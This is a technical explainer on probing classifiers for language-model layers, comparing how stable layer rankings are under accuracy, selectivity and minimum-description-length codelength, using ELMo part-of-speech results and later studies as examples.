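# Stability of layer rankings from probing: accuracy compared with codelength across random seeds, probe settings and compression methods

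## Probes, layer rankings and what can change between runs

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal vectors to find out what information those vectors hold. Language models compute these vectors in a series of layers. Researchers often train one probe per layer and rank the layers from best to worst by probe score. People usually take this layer ranking to show where in the model a kind of information is located.

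The ranking of layers can depend on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes to label words with their part of speech (noun, verb, adjective and so on), using different layers of one language model. With the seed set to 1, layer 1 ranked above layer 2, with 97.48% of the test words labelled correctly compared with 97.31%. With the seed set to 0, layer 2 ranked higher, with 97.48% compared with 97.38% for layer 1. The model, the task and the test words were the same in both runs. Both leads are small. On a test set of 56,684 words, 0.17 percentage points is about 96 words and 0.10 points is about 57.

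### Representations and probes

A language model turns each word of a text into a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer computes new vectors from those of the layer below. A word's vector at a given layer is called its representation at that layer. Some studies instead use a single vector for a whole sentence or text.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes probing formally. A model *f* represents an input *x* at layer *l* as *f_l(x)*, and a probe *g* maps this representation to a predicted property *z*, such as a part of speech. The researcher trains and tests *g* on labelled examples and reports a performance figure, usually accuracy. Belinkov points out that this figure depends on the probe and the labelled examples as well as the model. A layer ranking compares these figures across layers, so it also depends on all three.

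To train a probe, the researcher freezes the model's weights, runs the labelled sentences through the model and stores the vectors from one layer. The probe takes one stored vector *h* and outputs a probability for every label. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes softmax(*Ah* + *b*), where *A* is a matrix, *b* is a vector, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts *A* and *b* in small steps so that the correct labels get more probability. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, adds one or more hidden layers between the vector and the output, which lets the probe learn patterns that no linear probe can.

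Voita and Titov used an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, one of the default probes in Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). On a vector of 1,024 numbers, this probe has about 2.1 million weights, compared with about 46,000 for a linear probe. After each pass through the training data, they measured the probe's loss on a separate development set. They halved the learning rate whenever the loss did not reach a new minimum, and stopped training after four such passes in a row. They then computed accuracy, the share of test words for which the most probable label was correct.

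### ELMo and the part-of-speech data

*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, the model used in those runs. ELMo combines a network that reads text forwards and predicts the next word with one that reads it backwards and predicts the previous word. It has three layers, numbered from 0. Layer 0 represents a word using only its characters, so the word has the same layer-0 vector in every sentence. Layers 1 and 2 each join a forward and a backward vector, which depend on the rest of the sentence. In the paper's example, the contextual vector for "play" in a sentence about baseball was close to the vector for another sporting use of the word, and its vector in a sentence about Broadway was close to the one for another theatrical use.

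The labels come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with a part-of-speech tag on every word. Its 45 tags are finer than the categories of school grammar, with separate tags for singular, plural and proper nouns. The training part has 39,832 sentences and 950,028 words, the development part has 40,117 words, and the test part has 2,416 sentences and 56,684 words. Most of these words are easy to tag. A probe with 97.48% accuracy makes about 1,430 errors on the whole test set, so two good layers differ only in how they do on a small number of hard cases. Hewitt and Liang describe one type of hard case using the phrase "rental equipment", where the treebank marks "rental" as an adjective. Their MLP probes tagged it correctly, but their linear probes labelled it a noun.

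ELMo is old and far behind the models researchers probe in 2026, but it is still the reference case for the stability of layer rankings because Voita and Titov ran the main tests on it.

### Why researchers rank layers

The ELMo paper included an early layer ranking. With a linear probe, Peters and colleagues got a part-of-speech accuracy of 97.3% from layer 1 and 96.8% from layer 2. The order reversed when the task was to choose the right dictionary sense of a word, with F1 scores of 67.4 for layer 1 and 69.0 for layer 2 (F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of cases found). They concluded that the lower layer holds more about syntax and the higher layer more about meaning, and that ELMo users should use all its layers. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018) extended the comparison to three types of network and found that part-of-speech accuracy peaked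 at a low layer in each (the bottom layer in one, the second in another and the third in the last). The accuracies for these models ranged only from 97.2% to 97.4%.

Researchers still use probes to compare layers, now in much larger models. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 linear-probe evaluations on vision and language models to find which internal vectors work best as input for other tasks. The final layer, the usual choice, was often not the best. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector for unwanted behaviour that reads from a single layer. The researchers scored all 32 layers and chose the earliest one with the highest score.

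For purposes like these, a mistake about which of two near-equal layers is better matters little, since either would do. For example, *BLADE* (2026) selects four layers and trains a probe on them to detect when a model has reasoned for long enough to answer. Across ten runs on the same data split, it selected largely different layers, with rank correlations near zero, but the probe's performance barely changed. Such a mistake matters much more when the ranking is itself the finding, as in the claim that a model encodes syntax in its lower layers.

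### What can vary while the model stays fixed

Even when a model's weights are fixed, the ranking of its layers can change with the probe's random seed, the probe settings, the amount of labelled data and the scoring measure.

The probe seed sets the probe's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training examples. Probes that start from different weights become slightly different classifiers and label some borderline words differently. Whether this changes a ranking depends on how far apart the layers' scores are. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) probed the language model GPT-OSS-20B layer by layer, with five seeds per layer. On one four-way task, a linear probe's average scores for layers 3 to 6 were within 0.004 of one another, while the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 0.008. A single run per layer could easily have put those four layers in any order.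 Small test sets increase the variation between seeds. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) used 48 hand-written items and three seeds, and their best probe's accuracy for one model had a standard deviation of 0.064, or about three items.

Researchers choose a probe's settings before training: the number and size of hidden layers, when to stop, and regularisation, which keeps the probe from fitting its training examples too closely. Hewitt and Liang varied all of these on ELMo. They found that layer 1 beat layer 2 by 0.6 points with a linear probe, but by only 0.3 with a one-hidden-layer MLP. Voita and Titov tried ten settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. Layer 1 led in all ten of their reported results, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. The lead was smallest with the default probe, the one whose ranking flipped with the seed. Flips are probably less likely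 in the other settings, where the gap between the layers was larger.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, show that the order of two representations can change as the labelled training set grows. This is because a probe may learn faster from one representation but perform better on the other once it has enough data. For example, a layer that ranks above another when the probe is trained on 400 sentences may rank below it when the probe is trained on 40,000.

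Researchers who train the same probes on the same data can still rank the layers differently if they use different scoring measures. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, but layer 2 scored higher once they subtracted each probe's accuracy on a control task, which a probe can solve only by memorising words.

Hardware and software are also a minor source of variation. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examined how numerical precision and batch size shift the vectors that a fixed model computes. Probes trained at different precisions differed in accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points on two text-classification tasks. That difference is small but larger than either lead in the ELMo example, so anyone comparing layers that close should compute all the vectors the same way.

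Unlike the probe seed, the pretraining seed fixes the language model's starting weights and the order of its training text, so changing it produces a new model with new representations. If the best layer for part of speech changes between two such models, the models may really differ, and a better probe would not remove that difference. A change between two probe seeds comes from the measurement, because the representations are identical. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten pretraining seeds at each of five model sizes. Probing results were broadly consistent across seeds, even though models from different seeds agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers. But the study blended all the layers into one vector before probing, so its results don't show whether a layer ranking would stay the same under a new pretraining seed. Voita and Titov's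 five seeds, 0 to 4, were all probe seeds on a single trained ELMo.

### Accuracy and log loss

Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy, but they train the probe to minimize log loss. For one word, log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 bits, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit. A probe that spreads its probability evenly over all 45 tags has a loss of log2 45, or about 5.5 bits.

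In the earlier example, "rental equipment", the correct tag for "rental" is adjective. Suppose the probe divides all its probability between adjective and noun.

| Probability given to "adjective" | Counts towards accuracy as | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | correct | 0.01 bits |
| 0.51 | correct | 0.97 bits |
| 0.49 | wrong | 1.03 bits |
| 0.01 | wrong | 6.64 bits |

In a two-label task, if a new seed lowers the probability of a word's correct label from 0.51 to 0.49, the prediction goes from correct to wrong, although log loss on that word rises by only 0.06 bits. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.51, accuracy stays the same while log loss rises by almost a full bit. Two layers can therefore have equal accuracy but quite different log loss, and the layer with higher accuracy can have worse log loss. A weakness of log loss is that a few confident errors, at six or seven bits each,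 can outweigh many small improvements elsewhere.

### Three responses to the puzzle

Voita and Titov want to replace accuracy with codelength, the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the representations. This includes the extra bits needed because the probe has to be learned. In their tests, codelength ranked the layers in the same order with every seed. Another option is to keep accuracy, choose the probe carefully, as Hewitt and Liang recommend, and repeat every run with several seeds before ranking the layers. The work of Whitney and colleagues suggests the more cautious view that a ranking by either measure holds only for a stated amount of data and a stated family of probes.

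## The view that accuracy works if the probe is well chosen and the runs are repeated

When ELMo's layers change order between random seeds, supporters of accuracy can treat this as ordinary measurement noise, which will sometimes reverse the order of two nearly equal values. On this view, researchers should choose the probe carefully, repeat the runs, and call two layers tied when the gap between them is no bigger than the variation between runs.

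### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang argued for choosing the probe carefully because they worried that a high score might come from the probe learning the task itself. If a representation keeps all the information in the input, a large enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. High accuracy would then be weak evidence that the model had learned parts of speech.

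Their control task measures how much a probe can learn by memorising. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each word type (distinct word) one of the 45 tags at random, drawing common tags more often than rare ones to match the treebank. Every occurrence of a word has the same tag, so if "run" is assigned the determiner tag, it is labelled a determiner throughout the training and test data. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same vectors with these labels.

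Because the random tags are drawn independently, knowing the tag of "run" doesn't help the probe predict the tag of "walk". The probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorise that word's tag. At best, it can get every word seen in training right and guess the rest. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, so a selective probe does well on real tags and badly on random ones.

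The fixed tag per word type is essential. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) used plain random labels as its control instead, and control accuracy stayed near chance at every point probed. As the researchers note, this kind of control does not measure a probe's capacity. A probe may memorise the random labels in training, but they have no pattern that carries over to the test examples.

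### The search for a selective probe

Hewitt and Liang first tried the usual probes on layer 1 of ELMo, then looked for settings that raised selectivity without lowering accuracy much. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points, and occasional discrepancies of 0.1 are due to rounding.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
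| MLP-1 (one hidden layer, 1,000 units) | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP-2 (two hidden layers, 1,000 units each) | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP-1 with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three default probes are almost equal on real tags, but the MLPs are far better at memorising random ones. The MLP's extra tenth of a point may therefore come from its greater capacity.

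They tried six ways of limiting complexity:

- restricting the rank of a linear probe's matrix, which leaves it fewer free directions to use
- shrinking an MLP's hidden layers
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the input and hidden layers during training
- training on 4,000 or 400 sentences instead of 39,832
- weight decay, a penalty on large weights
- stopping training after a fixed number of steps

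Dropout and early stopping did not work reliably, although dropout was the most popular method at the time. With 40% dropout, the selectivity of MLP-2 fell from 4.2 to 3.4. The other methods could all produce an accurate and selective probe, but only within a narrow range of settings, which a researcher has to search for.

A well-chosen probe is sometimes nonlinear. On a harder task, finding each word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree, the best MLP after tuning was 92.8% accurate, compared with 91.0% for a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words). Simple probes seem unable to extract some of the information about trees.

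More capacity can also cause errors. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLPs on part-of-speech tagging and compared their mistakes. The MLPs often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, though the treebank labels it singular. The linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLPs picked up separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" and combined them.

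These results are a good defense of accuracy against Voita and Titov's criticism. The ranking that flipped came from MLP-2 with 1,000 units per layer, which has the lowest selectivity in the table. A new seed should be less likely to reverse the linear probe's 0.6-point gap, which amounts to about 240 of the 40,117 development words on which Hewitt and Liang measured accuracy. This evidence is indirect because they did not report how much their accuracies varied between seeds.

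### Selectivity reverses the order of ELMo's layers

Hewitt and Liang also compared the two layers by selectivity. As a baseline, they added an untrained network that uses random weights to mix ELMo's character-based word vectors, so each word's representation includes information about its context.

| Representation | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | MLP-1: accuracy | MLP-1: selectivity |
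|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With both probes, layer 1 has higher accuracy and layer 2 has higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang explain this by word identity. A probe that can identify a word can usually predict its tag, since most words nearly always have the same one. Layer 1 is closer to the character-based input, so words are probably easier to identify there. A probe on layer 1 could then score well by identifying words and learning their usual tags, relying less on any grammatical information ELMo had computed.

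The baseline results fit this explanation. Probes on layer 2 are barely more accurate than probes on an untrained network, and with the MLP they are slightly less accurate. However, selectivity is much lower for the untrained network, which suggests that probes rely heavily on word identity there but not on layer 2.

Hewitt and Liang describe selectivity as consistently higher on layer 2 than on layer 1 across all probes and both tasks. But in their own results for the tree task, the bilinear probe had a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

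Researchers who choose a selective probe must still decide whether to rank layers by accuracy or by selectivity. A researcher who picks the probe by selectivity will put layer 1 first if they rank by accuracy and layer 2 first if they rank by selectivity. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents part of speech better.

### Do control tasks isolate the probe?

Control tasks are supposed to measure the probe and not the representation. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found evidence against this. They replaced the probe with a prompt made of 200 vectors, followed by a sentence and the word to be tagged. They gave this to the language model GPT-2 and read the answer from the probabilities of new symbols that stood for the tags. They trained only the 200 vectors.

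Prompting learned almost nothing on its own in one test, but it was the least selective of three methods in another. In the first test, its part-of-speech accuracy was 94.28% with the trained GPT-2 and 13.14% with a randomly weighted GPT-2, barely above the 12.58% that comes from always giving the most common tag. An MLP probe still reached 47.89% on the random model. In the second test, prompting scored 74.48% on a control task with the trained model. Its selectivity, which Hewitt and Liang define as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, was 19.80, compared with 24.43 for the MLP and 40.81 for logistic regression (a linear probe).

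Li and colleagues then ran the control task on the random GPT-2. Control accuracy fell from 74.48% to 7.66% for prompting, from 69.58% to 45.71% for the MLP and from 48.75% to 35.76% for logistic regression. It should have stayed about the same if it depended on the probe alone, so a probe's ability to memorise random tags also depends a good deal on its input vectors.

The objection seems to have no direct published reply. But Hewitt and Liang already assume, when they compare layers, that words are easier to recognise from some representations than from others, so the result is less surprising for layers than for control tasks in general. Prompting is also an unusual case, because its trained vectors change what GPT-2 computes, whereas an ordinary probe reads fixed vectors. The objection matters less for comparing two ordinary probes on the same layer than for comparing layers, where a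 difference in selectivity reflects both how well the probe finds the property and how easily it recognises words.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found negative selectivity on two tasks about grammatical trees at every stage of training, in two models. The paper attributes this to how easily a linear probe can read word identity from the models' vectors. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so it was useful for tracking change even though its absolute level was hard to interpret.

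Control tasks catch false results in practice. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), MLP probes seemed to succeed on a task about the colours of objects. For all six models tested, the right answer was among the probe's top ten guesses at least 82% of the time. The control probes did as well or better, so all six apparent successes were false. For one Llama model, the score was 0.824 on the real task and 0.882 on the control.

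*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) builds its control around a different shortcut. A probe could have scored well just by working out how far along a chain of reasoning a vector came from, so the control gives all vectors from the same position the same random label.

### Rankings across classifiers and training sizes

A researcher who uses a selective probe must still make other choices, such as the type of classifier and the amount of training data. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much these choices affect a ranking, though they ranked sentence encoders (systems that turn a whole sentence into one vector) rather than layers. Their seven encoders ranged from simple averages of word vectors to BERT, a language model from 2018. They scored each encoder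 on nine English tasks, such as detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. They used four classifiers (logistic regression, an MLP, a random forest and naive Bayes) and six training sizes from 2,000 to 100,000 sentences.

They compared rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They counted a correlation as zero when it was too weak to tell from chance. When only the training size changed, the average correlation was about 0.8 for logistic regression, the MLP and the random forest, and 0.63 for naive Bayes. For the worst pairs of sizes, the correlation was around 0.5 for the first three and 0.17 for naive Bayes.

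Changing the classifier made more difference. Logistic regression and the MLP correlated fairly well, at 0.78 on average. The random forest's correlation with each of them was about 0.6, and naive Bayes correlated only weakly with the others (0.15 to 0.29).

Eger and colleagues then looked for a "region of stability", the settings whose rankings are similar to those from most other settings. For each task, they found the order of encoders that agreed best, on average, with the rankings from all 24 combinations of classifier and training size. They scored each combination by how closely its rankings matched those orders across all nine tasks. Logistic regression with 10,000 training sentences scored highest, with 7.6 out of 9. Training sets of 100,000 sentences, the usual size in the field, were among the least stable.

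They warn that this region is not a "region of truth", because most settings could agree on a wrong order, for example if they share a bias. Another reason for caution is that their results in Turkish, Russian and Georgian mostly had zero or weak correlations with their English results.

Neighbouring layers of one model are usually much more alike than BERT and an average of word vectors, so layer rankings may well be less stable than rankings of those two. Li and colleagues have some direct evidence about layers. They estimated the average depth at which GPT-2 holds five kinds of linguistic information. Part of speech came out shallowest with an MLP probe but deepest with prompting, even after they averaged over five seeds.

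### How much data a comparison needs

*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a five-step method for checking whether a dataset is large enough to tell two probing configurations apart. A configuration consists of a task, a source of vectors (such as one layer of a model) and a classifier.

1. Choose two configurations that differ in one respect, for instance the layer, and run both on a small pilot dataset. Call their accuracies R₁ and R₂.
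2. If the gap is tiny, around half a percentage point, check whether it exists at all. Repeat the pilot on different samples, or rotate which parts of the data serve for training and testing. If the two configurations still look the same, treat them as tied. More data will not help.
3. Otherwise, take half the gap as the largest error to allow in each accuracy. If neither accuracy is off by more than that, the order cannot reverse.
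4. Find the number of training examples that guarantees an error this small. The formula they use is *n* = 8 ln(2|F|/δ) / (R₁ − R₂)², where |F| is the number of different classifiers the probe could turn into and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, which they set at one in 100 million.
5. Add validation and test data in the usual proportions.

Because of the square in step 4, a gap half as large needs four times as much data. One example compared BERT with a copy trained further on scrambled sentences. The pilot gap was 13 points, and the formula gave a requirement of 22,263 training examples.

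The calculation puts the wrong number of possible classifiers into the formula. It uses 2³² × (*D* + 1), where *D* + 1 is the number of weights and each weight can take 2³² values. The weights vary independently, so the number should be 2³² raised to the power *D* + 1. With that correction, the worked example would need about 8.2 million training examples instead of 22,263. The guarantee therefore does not cover the recommended sizes.

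A separate simulation does support them. Zhu and colleagues drew many samples from the test set and counted how often McNemar's test, a standard statistical test, found a difference between the two configurations. Their target was at least 80% of the time. For BERT against its scrambled copy, 256 test examples were enough. For BERT against GloVe, an older set of word vectors, on a task about verb tense, the gap was mostly between 3 and 5 points and they needed 4,096 examples. For logistic regression against an MLP on the swapped-words task, with gaps of 0.7 to 2.2 points, even 16,384 were too few, and they treated the two as tied. The 0.6-point gap between ELMo's layers is smaller than any of these, although the treebank's test set is larger.

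Selectivity is the difference between two accuracies, each with its own error, so Zhu and colleagues show that its error bound is twice as wide as that of accuracy. By the rule in step 4, a gap of the same size would need four times as much data. But the gap between ELMo's layers is nine times as large in selectivity (5.4 points) as in accuracy (0.6 points), which more than offsets the wider error bound. Selectivity might therefore give a steadier ranking than accuracy, though Hewitt and Liang did not test this across seeds.

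McNemar's test accounts for chance in the choice of test words but not in the training of the probes, so it can show a significant difference between two layers whose order changes with the seed. The test statistic is the squared difference between the number of words that only the first probe gets right and the number that only the second gets right, divided by the sum of the two numbers. In the ELMo run where layer 1 led by 96 words, the layer 1 probe made about 1,428 errors and the layer 2 probe about 1,524. If the probes had 700 of these errors in common, only the layer 1 probe would be right on 824 words and only the layer 2 probe on 728. The statistic would then be 5.9, above the usual threshold of 3.84, so layer 1 would be significantly better in this run, even though layer 2 was ahead with another seed.

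Zhu and colleagues repeat their simulations with several seeds, but their test squares the difference, so their count of significant results combines wins for either side. Using the method to rank layers also requires checking that the same layer wins each time.

### How much current probes vary between runs

Recent studies give an idea of how large seed effects are, though many report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive example than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the researcher's choice of threshold between "yes" and "no" does not affect it.

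Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of repeated runs in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and trained each type of probe with 100 seeds. They also tested the designs on Gemma-2 9B, a smaller open model, with a range of ordinary classification tasks. On these tasks, the best of the 100 seeds beat the median seed by 0.011 AUROC on average. The gap between the best probe design and a linear probe was 0.109, about ten times as large. They conclude that practitioners should put more effort into designing the probe than into choosing the seed.

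Both numbers are too large to apply directly to layer rankings. Kramár and colleagues picked the best of 100 seeds by test score, which is an extreme case. If the scores follow a bell curve, two seeds chosen at random would differ by only about 0.005. The gap between designs is too large because they had tuned their training for bigger probes and their linear probe did badly. Logistic regression from an earlier study did much better on the same tasks, and the best designs beat it by only about 0.03. Design still matters more than the seed, but by less than a factor of ten.

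It is less clear whether simpler probes vary less. In the cyberattack experiments, the linear probe's weighted error rate was 0.064 with the median seed and 0.061 with the best one. For one of the more elaborate probes, the rates were 0.076 and 0.022. On Gemma, however, the badly tuned linear probe improved more with the best seed than any other design. All of these probes read from a single layer in the middle of the model, so the study has no layer ranking to compare across seeds.

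Other studies from 2026 show a similar range. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), the standard deviation across three seeds was below 0.02 AUROC for ten of eleven models. On their 48 test items, Lu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.625 for one Llama model with all three seeds, and 0.646, 0.604 and 0.729 for a Gemma model. The Gemma model therefore scored higher than the Llama model with two of the seeds and lower with the other.

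Repeated runs are now fairly common. For example, *RAPTOR* (2026) plots accuracy at each layer, averaged over five seeds, for 36 combinations of model and dataset. But "seed" can refer to different things. In *RAPTOR*, the seed sets the split between training and test data. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), each of three seeds sets both this split and the probe's starting weights, so the reported variation combines the two effects. This variation is useful for judging whether a result would hold on a new sample, but it is of little use for isolating the effect of the starting weights.

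Numerical noise is a much smaller problem. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* trained 768 probes and tested each one on vectors that the same model had computed with other batch sizes and levels of precision. When the vectors came from the end of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and in 74% of comparisons it did not change at all. Only 0.076% of predictions changed, and AUROC changed by at most 0.0005. Predictions changed more often when the vectors came from text that the model had generated, mainly because rounding differences had led the model to write different words. Each probe was trained only once, with one seed, so, as the paper acknowledges, the results don't show how 0.47 points compares with the effect of a new seed.

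### How many runs would be enough

The number of runs a ranking needs depends on the gap between the layers and the spread between seeds. The uncertainty in each layer's average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. With the figures from GPT-OSS-20B (layers 0.004 apart and a standard deviation of 0.008 between seeds), separating two layers by two standard errors would take about 32 seeds per layer, not five. Probes take little enough compute to make this practical, as the 100 seeds per probe in the Gemini work show. A gap of 0.001 would take about 512 seeds per layer, and it makes more sense to report those two layers as tied.

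## How codelength is measured

Repeating runs makes a ranking by accuracy more reliable, but accuracy doesn't measure how confident the probe was or how many examples it needed. Codelength depends on both, because it reflects how hard the probe was to learn as well as how many bits are needed to send the labels.

### Alice, Bob and the uniform code

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, describe the setting with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the same *n* inputs in the same order, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send Bob every label without error, in as few bits as possible. Voita and Titov applied this to probing by using a layer's representations as the inputs. In the part-of-speech task, Alice and Bob both have one layer's vectors for the 950,028 training words, and only Alice has the tags.

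Alice could ignore the vectors and use the uniform code, which treats all *K* labels as equally likely and uses log2 *K* bits per label. With 45 tags, encoding all the treebank's labels this way takes about 5.2 million bits. Researchers often report compression, which is the uniform codelength divided by the measured codelength.

### Why log loss is a codelength

Alice can save bits by giving short codewords to probable labels. For example, three labels could have the codewords 0, 10 and 11. No codeword is the beginning of another, so Bob always knows where one ends. The lengths of 1, 2 and 2 bits suit labels with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, because they equal minus log2 of those probabilities.

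Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that for any set of probabilities, there is a code that gives an outcome with probability *p* a codeword of −log2 *p* bits, rounded up. If the outcomes follow those probabilities, no other code is shorter on average. Short codewords are scarce, since there are only two of one bit and four of two bits. Shortening the codeword for one label therefore means lengthening another, just as raising one probability means lowering another.

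A probe produces a set of probabilities for every word. If Bob has the same probe as Alice, she can use its probabilities to choose the codewords, and the total length is

L(y | x) = −Σᵢ log2 p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of word *i*. This is the probe's log loss in bits, added up over all the words. Rounding up every codeword would waste bits, but Alice can encode the whole sequence at once and lose at most one bit overall. In practice nobody sends anything. Researchers compute only the length, which takes no more than the probabilities.

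### Why the probe adds to the cost

The formula assumes that Bob already has the probe, but he can't train it because he has no labels. If the probe's own length weren't counted, Alice could train one large enough to memorise every tag, and the rest of the message would shrink to almost nothing. Grünwald points out that anyone who has already seen the data can invent a code that sends all of it as a single "1". A codelength is therefore meaningful only if Alice and Bob fix the code before they see the labels.

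Under this rule, purely random labels are incompressible. Blier and Ollivier prove that, with any method, the chance of beating the uniform code by more than δ + 1 bits on such labels is at most 2 to the power −δ, which is about one in a million for δ = 20. A large network can fit random training labels perfectly, but describing that network takes at least as many bits as it saves. In Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, by contrast, every occurrence of a word has the same random tag, so Alice can save bits on the repeats.

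The obvious way to include the probe is to send its weights first and then the labels. This is a two-part code:

L(two-part) = L(weights) − Σᵢ log2 p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Computers usually store a weight in 32 bits. The default probe for ELMo has about 2.1 million weights, so sending them would take about 66 million bits, roughly 13 times as many as the uniform code uses for all the tags. Even a linear probe's weights would take about 1.5 million bits. With the online code, in which Alice never sends the weights, Voita and Titov measured a total of only 96,000 bits for layer 1.

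### The online code

The online code works because Bob can train the probe himself once he has some of the labels.

1. Alice and Bob agree on the kind of probe, the training procedure, the random seed and the order of the examples. They also divide the data into blocks that end at positions t₁, t₂ and so on up to *n*.
2. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with the uniform code.
3. Both of them train a probe on those labels. They use the same seed and procedure, so they get identical probes.
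4. Alice uses this probe to encode the labels from t₁ + 1 to t₂, and Bob decodes them.
5. Both train a new probe on all t₂ labels and use it for the next block. They repeat this until Bob has everything.

With *S* blocks, the length is

L(online) = t₁ log2 K − Σₛ Σᵢ log2 pₛ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here pₛ is the probe trained on the first tₛ labels, *s* runs from 1 to *S* − 1, and for each *s* the inner sum covers the next block of labels, from tₛ + 1 to tₛ₊₁. Each probe predicts labels it has not trained on, so a probe that has only memorised its training examples will predict the next block badly, which makes the code longer.

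Voita and Titov end the first block at 0.1% of the data and double the end point each time until it reaches 3.2%. The remaining blocks end at 6.25%, 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100%, so the amount of training data roughly doubles at every step. For the treebank, the first block has about 950 words, whose labels take 5,200 bits to encode whichever layer is probed. The last block has half of all the labels, about 475,000, and their codelength depends on a single probe trained on the other half.

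The doubling also limits the computation needed. The code needs ten probes, but their training sets add up to almost exactly 100% of the data, so training all ten takes about as much computation as training one probe on the full dataset for the same number of passes. Retraining after every label would be more exact but far slower. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, define their codelength in this label-by-label form and report the average number of bits per label. They use it to test if the words that an explanation highlights reveal whether a model answered from a supplied text or from memory.

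### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 labels, each with two possible values, and the blocks end at labels 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. The uniform code uses one bit per label, so the first 100 labels take 100 bits. The table gives invented codelengths for the remaining 900 labels when probing two layers, A and B.

| Labels | Training labels | A: bits per label | A: total bits | B: bits per label | B: total bits |
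|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.2 | 120 | 0.2 | 120 |
| All | | | 330 | | 430 |

The final probes for the two layers reach the same loss, 0.2 bits per label, so comparing only those probes would rank the layers equally. Layer B's codelength is 100 bits longer because its probes needed more examples to reach that loss. Compression is about 3.0 (1,000/330) for layer A and about 2.3 (1,000/430) for layer B.

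### Data cost and model cost

Alice never sends the probe's weights in the online code, but the total codelength still includes extra bits because the probe has to be learned. To estimate how many, Voita and Titov train one more probe on the whole dataset and add up its log loss over all the labels. This sum is the data component, the length of the message if Bob already had the final probe. The rest of the online codelength is the model component.

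Suppose the final probe in the example also has a loss of 0.2 bits per label. The data part of the codelength is then 200 bits for both layers, and the model part is 130 bits for A and 230 bits for B, so the layers differ only in the model part. In every layer, 80 bits of the model part come from the first block, where Alice used 1 bit per label instead of 0.2.

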